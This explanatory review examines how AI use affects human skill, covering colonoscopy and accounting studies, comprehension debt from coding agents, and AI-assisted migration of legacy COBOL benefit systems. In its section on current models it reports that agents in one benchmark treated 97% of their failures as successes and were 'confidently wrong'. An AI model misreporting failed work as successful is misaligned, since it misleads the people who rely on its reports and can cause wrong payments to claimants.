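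Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill only in this study, and noted that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues later described their own work as generating a hypothesis rather than settling the question.

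A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the earlier Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

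| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The study doesn't rule out a modest loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall of roughly five points. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on the AI much. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady over three years.

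Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore fade once the AI is gone, which would suggest a lapse of attention rather than forgetting. A doctor used to seeing markers on the screen may search less carefully on a day without them, and then readjust. The accountants had a different problem, because they did not know the allocation existed and could not have fixed that by trying harder.

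### Other tests without the assistant

Experiments with chatbots and similar tools also give mixed results. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), researchers gave some participants an AI assistant for a task that involved finding the root cause of a problem. Everyone then answered questions about the task unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better than similarly educated participants who had worked alone. But the test came straight after the task, so it shows only that using AI once did no immediate harm.

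Studies of students are less reassuring. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice, but when they later worked without it, they did worse than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor, with structured support, avoided most of the harm. These students were still learning, so they resemble Amy more than Sue. The result suggests that a tool's design affects how much its users learn.

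The evidence on office workers is mostly self-reported. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, many said they were reluctant to do tasks by hand or found it difficult. One said of reviewing résumés, "I'm not going to read that." Being reluctant to do a task doesn't mean they can't do it, and the interviews can't show how well these recruiters would work by hand if they had to. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and skills, also distinguishes how well people perform with AI from what they can still do without it.

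### Skills that deserve to be lost

One could still think the Finnish firm was right to buy the program, despite what happened there. Before it arrived, the accountants' reports often contained errors or unclear items that the tax office had to ask about. Afterwards these almost disappeared, and the accountants enjoyed their work more. The accountants themselves pleaded for the automation to come back. Their manager said profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the way to go. Several years of better reports may well have been worth a difficult year or two at the end.

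Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that some skills should go. Drivers of automatic cars don't need to change gear by hand, and practising an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for medicine in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

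That condition is reasonable but hard to apply without knowing which abilities those are. The Finnish accountants could do without most of the arithmetic, but they needed to know that the allocation existed, which the program had made easy to overlook. The manager who praised automation also said that if a program miscalculated, people who had lost their know-how wouldn't notice that a number looked wrong.

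The firm eventually began adding automation for the repetitive parts of fixed-asset work, while expecting the whole team, rather than one specialist, to understand the rules. A benefits office could similarly let its clerks lose speed on the form while making sure they still know about the second save.

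## Do programmers understand the code that agents write and maintain?

The Finnish accountants lost their skill at a task, but programmers who hand work to an agent can keep their general skills and still stop understanding a particular program, because the agent keeps changing it and nobody studies the changes. Comprehension debt, also called cognitive debt, is the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it must understand to change that software safely.

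Suppose the benefits agency has to start paying a new allowance. A programmer asks an agent to add it, the agent edits four of the programs that run overnight, the tests pass, and the change goes live the same week. The programmer can make the change this way without learning which four programs deal with allowances or why one of them has to run last. Making it by hand might have taken two months, but the programmer would have learned both in the process.

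Agents already write most of the code at some companies. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that its agent Claude Code wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Few benefits agencies can be near that figure.

### Debt in code, in people and in documents

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992, when he compared releasing immature code to borrowing money. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, keeps the term and adds cognitive debt and intent debt.

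Technical debt is in the code. In the benefits agency, the rule that ignores claims saved only once might appear in three programs, so anyone who changes the rule has to change it in all three.

Cognitive debt is a gap in people's understanding of the code. If nobody on the team knows that a rule appears in three programs, a programmer will change it in only one and be surprised by the result.

Intent debt consists of missing documentation. Without a record of whether the rule was meant to guard against mistaken entries, the team can't tell whether a new system should keep it.

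In Storey's account, cognitive debt belongs to a team rather than a person. No one has to understand the whole system, as long as the team collectively understands enough to change it safely. Each kind of debt can also make the others worse. A programmer who doesn't know the reason for a rule is more likely to add a clumsy exception to it, which makes the code harder for the next person to understand. Storey thinks AI may well reduce technical debt, by tidying code and writing tests, while increasing the other two.

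Storey's main example is a team of students on an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the product were supposed to fit together. This is one teacher's account of one team, and students in a hurry had the same problem long before AI.

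Storey accepts that the problem is old, and claims only that AI makes the gap grow faster and makes it harder to notice. Storey's warning signs support the first point, because they include several that most owners of a COBOL system would have recognised in 1995: programmers who are reluctant to touch the system, changes with surprising effects, newcomers who can't get up to speed, and reliance on one or two people who understand how everything works.

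Storey uses the terms to mean a team's shared understanding, while most experiments measure what one person knows about one piece of code. These experiments can't detect whether a colleague would have known what that person didn't.

### Searching for planted errors

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes one of the few experiments on how well people understand code they have just produced. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew Java.

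The experiment had a crossover design, so each participant worked under every condition and served as their own comparison. The three small tasks were removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task by hand, solved another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They also tested every solution and had participants fix any that failed, so both the handwritten and the AI-assisted code worked.

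The experimenter then gave participants a task they hadn't been told about. They had to find errors planted in the code, such as a number that was off by one or a reversed condition, by reading it, without running it or looking anything up. The experimenter had planted four errors in each program that a participant had produced and five in the unseen program, which the researchers had prepared.

| | Self-written code | Generated code | Unseen code |
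|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, adjusted | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Errors found from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | n/a |
| Marked lines that were correct after all | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People were therefore about 20% faster with code they had written themselves, and found 11% more of the errors in it. The researchers' main statistical test compared the time taken per error found, adjusted for differences such as programming skill and task order. All the differences on this measure were statistically significant. The one between generated and unseen code was very clear (p < 0.001), but the one between self-written and generated code only just passed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.043). The researchers did not separately test the share of errors found.

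Some of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. Participants said they found most of the errors in their own code because they remembered what they had originally typed. That helps an hour later, but probably much less after a year, when programmers have forgotten a lot of their own code.

The loss also looks small beside the time saved. People took almost 25 minutes on average to write a solution by hand and under 15 minutes with the chatbot, so they saved about ten minutes and then spent half a minute longer on the search. A manager could reasonably accept that trade-off. But people missed one in five errors in generated code, compared with about one in nine in their own, and in a benefits program a missed error can mean wrong payments.

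Oertel and colleagues measured how many lines of each person's final program came from the AI, and how much of the task description the person had pasted into the chat instead of writing their own request. People who scored high on both took much longer to find each error. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. The participants also chose how to use the chatbot, so those who copied everything may have been less interested or less able to begin with.

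The AI in this experiment was much less capable than current agents. It was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model that the researchers ran on their own equipment with reasoning mode off, and it failed the grading task on the first attempt in all ten of their trials. Participants had to notice and fix such mistakes, which probably taught them something about the code. A current agent would get these tasks right at once, leaving participants less to learn from. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model might also help, by producing code closer to what people expect.

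Each task also involved a single method, a short named block of code. Three participants thought the difference in their understanding was negligible at this size but would grow with the size of the program. The experiment did not test this.

### Agents compared with chatbots

A chatbot leaves people to fit its code into their program, while an agent does this for them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by having 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

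The students who used the agent finished faster and produced more accurate pages. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory. The agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower (p < 0.002), which is conventionally considered a large effect.

The last task was to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users had little advantage in this task. They had better code to build on but knew less about how it worked, and according to the researchers' analysis, these two differences had opposite effects on their performance.

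Part of the large gap comes from the questions themselves. Some were about which functions existed in the students' code, which a maintainer can look up. The agent users also did worse at explaining what a piece of code was for, which is more serious. But they did not clearly do worse on questions about what would happen if someone changed the code, which come closest to what a maintainer needs to know.

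Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully understood the code better, but still scored lower on average than the chatbot group. The seven who approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, although they had also known a little more at the start. The six who accepted edits by typing their next request averaged 62%. The students knew that the agent had left them with a weaker understanding of their code, but they preferred it anyway.

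Other experiments have had mixed results. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library, a collection of ready-made code. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), developers with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, though participants who let the AI direct the work struggled to explain it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a learning experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who'd had access to an AI assistant earlier scored 0.27 standard deviations higher.

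In most of these studies, people who asked for explanations or checked the AI's work did better than people who handed the whole job over. But in each case the participants chose how to work. Researchers would have to assign some people to engage and others to delegate to find out whether an agency could protect its programmers' understanding by telling them to engage more.

### How the debt builds up at work

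Experiments that last an hour or two can't show what happens in a company over months. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations and surveyed 80 more, all of whom build coding agents. Most of the interviewees also use agents in their own work.

Interviewees usually began with the volume of changes. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people have begun to give up on reading them. Another described a growing backlog of changes waiting for review. The code can also be hard to follow. Interviewees complained of agents that add another condition to an already long function, or write a second version of something without removing the first, so that a reader has to work through both.

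Teams often know that they don't fully understand the code agents write. Nobody has an urgent reason to study code that works, and there is always a deadline. One interviewee said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but carried on anyway. Lyu and colleagues use "comprehension debt" for understanding that a team knowingly puts off.

When a bug appears in code that nobody understands, some teams ask the agent to find and fix it, and then run regression tests, which check that everything that used to work still does. Lyu and colleagues report this practice as "53.9% effective", but 53.9% appears to be the share of survey respondents who rated it favourably on a five-point scale from "very ineffective" to "essential". Nobody counted how many of the repairs worked. The rating was the lowest of the 12 practices in the survey, even though the respondents build coding agents and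 might be expected to trust them.

One interviewee compared agents to early compilers. Programmers distrusted compilers at first and checked their output, but most eventually stopped writing machine code. If agents follow the same path, comprehension debt will matter only until people learn to trust them. The comparison is partly right, since hardly anyone at the benefits agency misses being able to read machine instructions. But a compiler follows published rules and gives the same result each time, while an agent has to guess what an ambiguous request means. Regression tests can catch a wrong guess only if somebody thought to test for it, and nobody would have written a test for the abandoned claims that the overnight job blocks by accident.

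Another proposal is for a team to preserve its specifications and tests rather than its code, and have an agent generate new code from them when needed. About 67% of the respondents rated this favourably, although Lyu and colleagues describe it as one interviewee's vision rather than an established practice. It would suit new systems better than legacy ones, whose owners usually lack the specifications.

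*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, company articles and similar pieces by people in the software industry. The writers of these pieces describe much the same process as Lyu's interviewees, with cognitive debt building up even though the code works and the tests pass. One contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Another points out that when a senior engineer leaves, some of their understanding survives in notes and colleagues' memories, but whatever an agent worked out during a session disappears when the session ends. An agency could prevent that by saving the agent's notes.

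Most of the remedies in these articles are familiar, such as working in pairs, keeping each change small enough to review, and writing down the reasons for decisions. A newer one is the comprehension gate, which keeps a change out of use until somebody has explained it. One article describes an agent that quizzes the developer about the new code and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. The review doesn't show whether any of these remedies work.

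The review also can't show how common the problem is, as Tavantzis and colleagues acknowledge. The number of articles peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey published a blog post about cognitive debt, so many of the writers may have got the idea from the same source. The reviewers excluded articles that only repeated Storey's position, but Storey also co-wrote the review.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they couldn't explain afterwards. Someone could agree after a single such experience, so the result shows that the experience is widespread but not how often it happens.

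Junior programmers may also be asking their colleagues different questions. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, 12 of 13 accounts described AI taking over questions about how to write something or which library to use. Juniors still asked senior staff about business rules, project conventions and the overall design. This is mildly encouraging for institutional knowledge, because losing those answers would harm an organisation most. However, a junior who asks fewer questions has fewer chances to hear about the second save by accident.

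### Code that the staff never wrote

Most of these studies compare code that people wrote themselves with code that an AI wrote for them. A programmer who joined the benefits agency last year wrote none of its COBOL, and perhaps nobody else who still works there did either. The whole system is unseen code to that programmer, with or without an agent. We can therefore infer very little about legacy systems from the 20% difference that Oertel and colleagues found between self-written and generated code.

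The more useful comparison is between changing an old program by hand and changing it with AI. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing this. Fifteen graduate students worked on part of an unfamiliar sports web application, about 3,800 lines long. They had 30 minutes to add one feature without AI, then 30 minutes to add another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

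With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the work in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their understanding of the codebase hardly changed. They answered 52% of the questions about it correctly after working by hand and 48% after working with Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

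The experiment had only 15 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of understanding. The students also used Copilot second, after half an hour with the application, when they should have known it better. Since their scores didn't rise, Copilot may have cancelled out some learning that would otherwise have taken place. Still, the students didn't understand the code very well after working by hand either, and the same is probably true of many people who maintain old systems.

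An agent can't take much understanding away from programmers who have little to begin with, but it can keep them from gaining more. Peter Naur thought that programmers build their theory of a program by working on it, and a newcomer to an old system learns it mainly through years of small repairs. If an agent does those repairs, the newcomer may be no more useful after five years than after one. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is relevant because its developers were learning something unfamiliar, but it involved only a single library and a quiz, which is very different from five years of maintenance.

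Programmers who know the old system could also lose their understanding of it. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people relied heavily on remembering what they had written. A veteran's memory of the overnight job is useful only while the job stays roughly the same, and an agent that makes hundreds of changes a year could make that memory outdated long before the veteran retires.

Latif and colleagues found that understanding was associated with having written the code or with the team sharing conventions for writing it, but not with seniority. This suggests that an agency could help people follow code they didn't write by requiring its AI agents to write all new COBOL in the same style, with the same names for the same things. This would help less with the existing code, which dozens of programmers may have written in dozens of styles since the 1970s.

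Using agents might even help with intent debt. The reasons behind many old rules were lost decades ago, so agents can't make that loss worse. A new change begins with a written request, in which the agency can record which law has changed and what it wants to happen. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports on two meetings of researchers and software companies, where industry participants said they were putting more effort into keeping specifications, prompts and records of agents' work alongside the code. An agency that did this could end up with a better record of the reasons for its new changes than for those it made decades ago.

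None of these experiments used COBOL, a mainframe, or programmers who maintain either. The results give some reason to expect that people who delegate a change learn less from it. They don't show how much knowledge an agency would lose over ten years, or whether its programmers could catch up later.

### Can a map of the code restore understanding?

Some researchers hope that a better interface can restore some of the understanding programmers lose when they delegate work to agents. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows a diagram of the software next to the chat with the agent. Each box stands for something the software does, and labelled arrows show how the parts work together. Boxes light up when the agent changes the code behind them, and the programmer can click on one to see more detail or ask for a change.

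The researchers gave 16 developers three tasks, each building on the last, in an existing program that converts text into web pages. Eight developers had the diagram and the other eight had only the chat. Everyone completed every task and then answered questions about the features they had just asked the agent to build.

The diagram made almost no difference to the median main score, which was 6.0 out of 16 with it and 5.5 without. People in both groups could therefore explain only about a third of what the researchers asked about, even though the agent had finished only minutes earlier and the interface was still open. There were too few participants to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

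Some results suggested that the diagram changed what people learned. Both groups earned 44 points on these questions, but the group with the diagram earned 37 for explaining how parts of the program related to each other, compared with 27 in the other group. The developers without the diagram were better at saying exactly where a piece of code was. This may be a good trade for maintenance, because programmers can use search to locate code but not to discover that two programs depend on each other.

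Developers with the diagram also kept up their pace, while the others took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first. Chou and colleagues think the diagram helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. People with the diagram also trusted the agent slightly less, which may be a good thing, although all eight admitted to accepting some changes without really checking them.

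The developers in this study had never understood the program, so the study can't show whether a diagram would help a team recover knowledge it once had. Large systems are also an obstacle, because the tool sends the whole project to an AI model in a single request and aims for no more than eight boxes, so that people can take in the diagram at a glance. In a diagram of Wisconsin's benefits system, each box would have to represent about a million lines of code.

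## Can AI recover lost knowledge and make replacement cheaper?

Nobody has to know all 8.6 million lines of COBOL to replace them. If AI models can read the code to answer questions as they come up, translate it and help test the result, it matters much less what the staff have forgotten.

The best argument against lock-in is that AI can recover lost knowledge and so make replacement cheaper. Leaving an old system is expensive largely because people have to work out what it does. Anthropic describes consultants who used to spend years mapping how a COBOL system worked. But the code survives, and it contains nearly everything the program does. An agency could therefore neglect its knowledge for ten years and pay to recover most of it later, probably for less, because the models keep improving. Everyone in the benefits office could forget about the second save without lasting harm, since an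 AI agent could still find the rule in the overnight job's code.

The argument accepts most of the worry, and denies only that regaining the knowledge costs more than the organisation can pay.

### What four lines of COBOL can tell a reader

Suppose the benefits agency's program contains this rule:

```
COMPUTE WEEKLY-BENEFIT = QUARTER-WAGES / 26
IF CLAIM-DATE < 870401
    ADD 5 TO WEEKLY-BENEFIT
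END-IF
```

The first line divides what a claimant earned in their best three months by 26. WEEKLY-BENEFIT holds only whole dollars, and COBOL drops the fraction unless the programmer adds the word ROUNDED. For someone who earned $7,175, exact division gives $275.96, but the program gives $275.

The other lines add $5 to claims from before 1 April 1987. But the date has only two digits for the year. A claim from 5 December 2026 has the date 261205, which is a smaller number than 870401, so the program adds $5 to that claim too. It has done the same for every claim since the start of 2000.

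An AI model could explain all this in seconds and then list every other program that compares dates the same way. Perhaps nobody at the agency knew about the extra $5, in which case the model has made a new discovery as well as recovering lost knowledge.

But nobody can tell from these lines why the program drops the cents. The law may require it, or somebody may have forgotten to type ROUNDED. The extra $5 looks like a mistake, but an official may have noticed it in 2000 and left it alone because benefits had fallen behind prices. An exact translation into Java would keep paying the $5 in either case. An agent can search old statutes and memos for the reason. If nobody wrote it down, the agency has to decide what it wants now, which it can often do by reading the current law.

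### Finding the rules and confirming them

A migration usually starts with a map of the system. In Anthropic's account, agents find where each program starts, which other programs it calls and which data it uses. The calls are fairly easy to find because the code names them. The link between the second save and the overnight job is harder to find, because the form never calls the job. It stores a record that the job looks for hours later. Anthropic says its agent can trace links like this, made through shared files and databases, that ordinary code analysis misses. The map also shows which parts of the system have few connections, so the agency can move those first.

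Next, the agents write out the business rules in plain language. A fluent summary can still be wrong, so it helps if a reader can check it. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I*, Kalohia describes a method in which conventional software first parses the code and traces how data moves through it. A language model then turns the result into structured specifications that link each requirement to the code behind it, so a reviewer who reads "drop the cents" can go straight to the line that does so.

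A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one. Rosenbaum, in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, argues that capturing most of the rules isn't good enough, because a migration depends on all of them. Linking each rule to its code could help with this too, since a simple program could then list every line that no rule refers to. Models also lack some of the experience that people use to interpret old code. Cognition (2026), which sells a coding agent, says veterans recognise what a piece of data is from decades of exposure to naming conventions and company habits.

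People then have to confirm the rules. Anthropic leaves it to a customer's COBOL engineers to supply the information the AI lacks about regulations, priorities and acceptable risk, and to decide which cases an expert should check by hand. But the agencies that most need help reading their code will often have the fewest people who can confirm what it means.

Still, confirming a rule takes much less time than finding it. An expert who needed ten minutes per rule could confirm 3,000 rules in about three months of full-time work. The agency could probably persuade a retired programmer to come back for three months, though not for five years. Some rules don't require a programmer, since a lawyer can confirm what the law requires about cents without reading any COBOL. The second save is more of a problem, because if the clerk has gone and only the agent enters claims, there may be nobody left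 who can tell whether the rule matters.

### Testing a program that came without tests

An equivalence test needs correct answers to compare with, and the old program can supply them. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (September 2026) describes how this worked for a European energy operator. The French AI company moved a 40,000-line reservoir simulator to C++ from Fortran 77, the 1977 version of a scientific programming language. The simulator had no tests, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and comments in the code.

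Before translating anything, Mistral built what it calls a parity harness. Agents added code to the Fortran program to save its internal values at particular points. A test framework then loaded those values and checked that the new C++ code produced the same numbers. In one run, the Fortran program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, so the C++ module had to produce the same value. The client's reservoir engineers identified the critical intermediate values, so the method still relied on people who knew which numbers mattered.

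Checking intermediate values can catch mistakes that cancel each other out in the final results. It also shows programmers where the numbers first diverged, so they have much less code to search.

A short example in Mistral's article shows, perhaps by accident, why reading the code isn't enough. The Fortran version looks up a position in a table of pressures once, elsewhere in the program, and uses it for every cell of the simulated reservoir. The C++ version looks up a position for each pressure it receives. The two can give different densities when the cells' pressures belong in different parts of the table. The example is only an illustration, but most readers would assume the two versions are equivalent, and comparing their numerical results could expose the difference.

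The agents that write the new code shouldn't also judge whether it is right. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* quotes Philip Ewels, who led a rewriting project called RustQC and describes agents as "confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss". Ewels never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work and built an independent set of tests instead.

The benefits agency could use a year of real claims as test cases and have agents invent thousands of unusual ones. The work would have been tedious for people, but agents can do it cheaply. One of the invented claims might reveal that the overnight job accidentally blocks abandoned claims. However, the tests would require the new program to add $5 to every claim until a person decided otherwise.

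### Three attempts at a translation

Mistral considers the translation of short pieces of code largely solved, but it needed three attempts to translate this program well. In the first, it gave each Fortran subroutine to a separate agent and let the agents work alone for a week. The resulting C++ worked, but it kept the structure of the Fortran. The whole program still shared one pool of global data and jumped from line to line as the original had.

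For the second attempt, Mistral had four agents work together on each module, as planner, coder, tester and reviewer. The code was much better, but the agents stalled when they hit a bug they couldn't fix after a few tries, with nobody there to help. Mistral then settled on having a person run the coding, testing and reviewing agents one module at a time and step in when they got stuck.

The result is encouraging for owners of old software because the simulator had many of the usual problems, including lost authors, cryptic six-character names and no tests. But Wisconsin's benefits system is more than 200 times as large. Mistral could also draw the simulator as a single tree of routines that call one another, whereas a benefits system consists of many programs that exchange files overnight in a fixed order, which must be reproduced when the system is moved.

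### Running both systems and switching over

Once a translated component passes its tests, the agency can run it alongside the old one. Each night both versions process the same claims, but only the old version issues payments. Staff investigate every difference in the morning. Anthropic recommends moving one component at a time and putting wrappers around the components that stay, so that a failure is small enough to correct.

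These differences are one of the best chances to recover knowledge. If the new version pays a claim that the old one ignored, somebody has to find out why, and may discover the block on abandoned claims.

Some differences will not appear during a trial, because parts of the code run only at the end of the tax year or during a recession. A three-month trial that finishes in November would miss the year-end statements unless the agency changed the date on a test copy. The agency also has to pay to maintain two systems during the trial. Before it relies on the new system, it needs a way to return to the old one, which TSB did not have in 2018.

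Agents speed up only some of this. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that agents can finish the code in months, but that change management still determines how fast the project moves.

The last few percent of the code can also take longer than the rest. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how Airbnb used AI to move its test files to newer software, in a project reported in March 2025. Automated attempts converted 75% of the files in four hours. Reaching 97% took more than four further days, and engineers using AI needed a week for the remaining 3%. The whole project took six weeks. Current models would probably do better, but these were test files, so a mistake in them could not cause a claimant to be underpaid.

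### How well current models do

Old languages are harder for AI models partly because there is less to learn from. According to OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026), models have seen less code and documentation in COBOL and Fortran than in Python. OpenAI built two tests to measure its progress, and 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026) reports the results.

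In one test, models had to write a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 87.4%, compared with 26.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. COBOL was the hardest language, at 72%.

The other test is closer to what a benefits agency needs. Models had to convert COBOL programs into C++, Python, Rust, Java or Kotlin with exactly the same behaviour, including how the programs round extra decimal places and handle missing records. OpenAI counts a migration as successful only if the converted program passes every test. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 97.9% when set to reason at length and 86.6% when set to reason briefly.

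A failure rate of 2.1% is low enough to change the economics of replacement, but it still leaves many programs to repair in a large system. The Bank of New York Mellon had 112,500 programs in 2012, so that rate would have meant repairing about 2,400 of them. With good tests, engineers would at least know which ones. According to 24matins, OpenAI itself says that production software still needs expert review and full tests against the business rules.

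GPT-6.1 Sol did much worse in an outside evaluation. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) gave models 40 working programs to rewrite in other languages, including ten COBOL systems to convert to Java, and then ran tests the models never saw. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 65.1% of the tests overall, and the published scores imply about 70% for the COBOL systems alone. The top model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.8% overall.

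The results would be far worse by OpenAI's all-or-nothing standard. Vals AI's breakdown of the 120 migrations between modern languages found that only Claude Fable 5 reproduced any programs exactly, and it reproduced 6. The current figure may be higher, because the breakdown omits Sonnet 5.5 and Vals AI has since revised its tests.

It isn't clear why the two evaluations differ so much. The COBOL systems in the Vals AI test include batch work, old file formats and terminal screens, and OpenAI's programs may have been simpler. An agency would be unwise to rely on the 97.9% figure before trying the model on its own code. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol's attempts at Vals AI's tasks cost an average of $6.51 and took about an hour and a half. At that price, even a flawed first draft is good value if the agency can find the flaws.

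Errors may be harder to find in COBOL than in newer languages. In *Legacy-Bench*, Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026), whose company, Factory, sells a coding agent, tested agents on hundreds of tasks in old languages. A faulty Java program often stops with a message that shows where the problem is, but a faulty COBOL program tends to keep running and produce plausible figures. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, and 24 of the 29 tests still passed. Across the benchmark, agents treated 97% of their failures as successes.

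The best of these early-2026 models solved only 34.8% of the COBOL tasks. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes in COBOL are still silent. Reviewers may also stop checking carefully as models improve, as the Finnish accountants did when their program kept getting things right.

### What the code leaves out

In *Lost in Translation*, Thomas (2026), writing as a senior vice president of IBM, argues that mainframe applications are hard to replace mainly because they depend on IBM's operating system, databases, security software and hardware, which translating the code does not change. IBM has tuned these parts to work together for decades. An owner who leaves has to redesign the data and replace the environment in which the programs run, while keeping every transaction intact. Thomas says a single machine can handle 25 billion encrypted transactions a day.

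This is a good argument for a large card network or a global bank but a weaker one for a state benefits agency, since 22 states had already left COBOL by 2020. Thomas also estimates that about 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other non-mainframe systems, where much of the objection does not apply.

*Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, on the website of the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, explains that the same COBOL code can behave differently depending on the compiler and the environment it runs in. No AI model could predict these differences from the code alone. For example, one compiler may keep more decimal places than another in the middle of a calculation. A benefit that should be exactly $276 could then come out a fraction below it, and the program would drop the fraction and pay $275.

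Cognition adds that coding agents work by running their code, looking at the result and trying again, which they can't do if the code runs only on a mainframe. This problem is partly solvable. Tchourakov and colleagues ran COBOL on ordinary computers with a free compiler, although they had to approximate mainframe-specific features. An agency could also, as Mistral did, record results from the original machine and use them to check the new code elsewhere. The agency would need access to the mainframe and someone who can operate it, so it should make the recordings before the last operator leaves.

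Almost everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cognition profit if owners use AI to modernise their code, and IBM profits if they stay on its mainframes. Rosenbaum, who co-founded the software company Swimm, says Anthropic's February 2026 post cut IBM's market value by $40 billion, and Thomas's reply is dated the same day as the post. Independent commentators have also questioned some of the claims. The Pragmatic Engineer says AI has made previously impractical migrations possible, but it considers OpenAI's $6 million cost figure for one of them inflated.

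IBM and its rivals both expect AI to help people understand old code, but they disagree about what the system's owner should do next. IBM's Thomas says that AI can preserve knowledge and ease the skills shortage as COBOL developers retire, and presents this as a reason to keep the mainframe.

### Looking for a finished project

The most ambitious public plan to replace COBOL with AI's help was for the US Social Security Administration. SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration’s software* (March 2025) relayed a WIRED report that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, planned to move the agency's 60 million lines of COBOL to another language within months. heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund* added that DOGE apparently intended to rely on AI.

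The agency had started a similar migration in 2017, which it expected to take five years, but stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic.

Critics objected mainly to the speed. In WIRED's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, a technologist at the agency, which pays benefits to more than 65 million people, warned about "invisible errors and omissions". In a letter to the agency's head, Senators Warren and Wyden supported modernisation but asked for proper testing. They pointed out that the agency already had its own plan, and that the DOGE staff had no experience with its COBOL systems.

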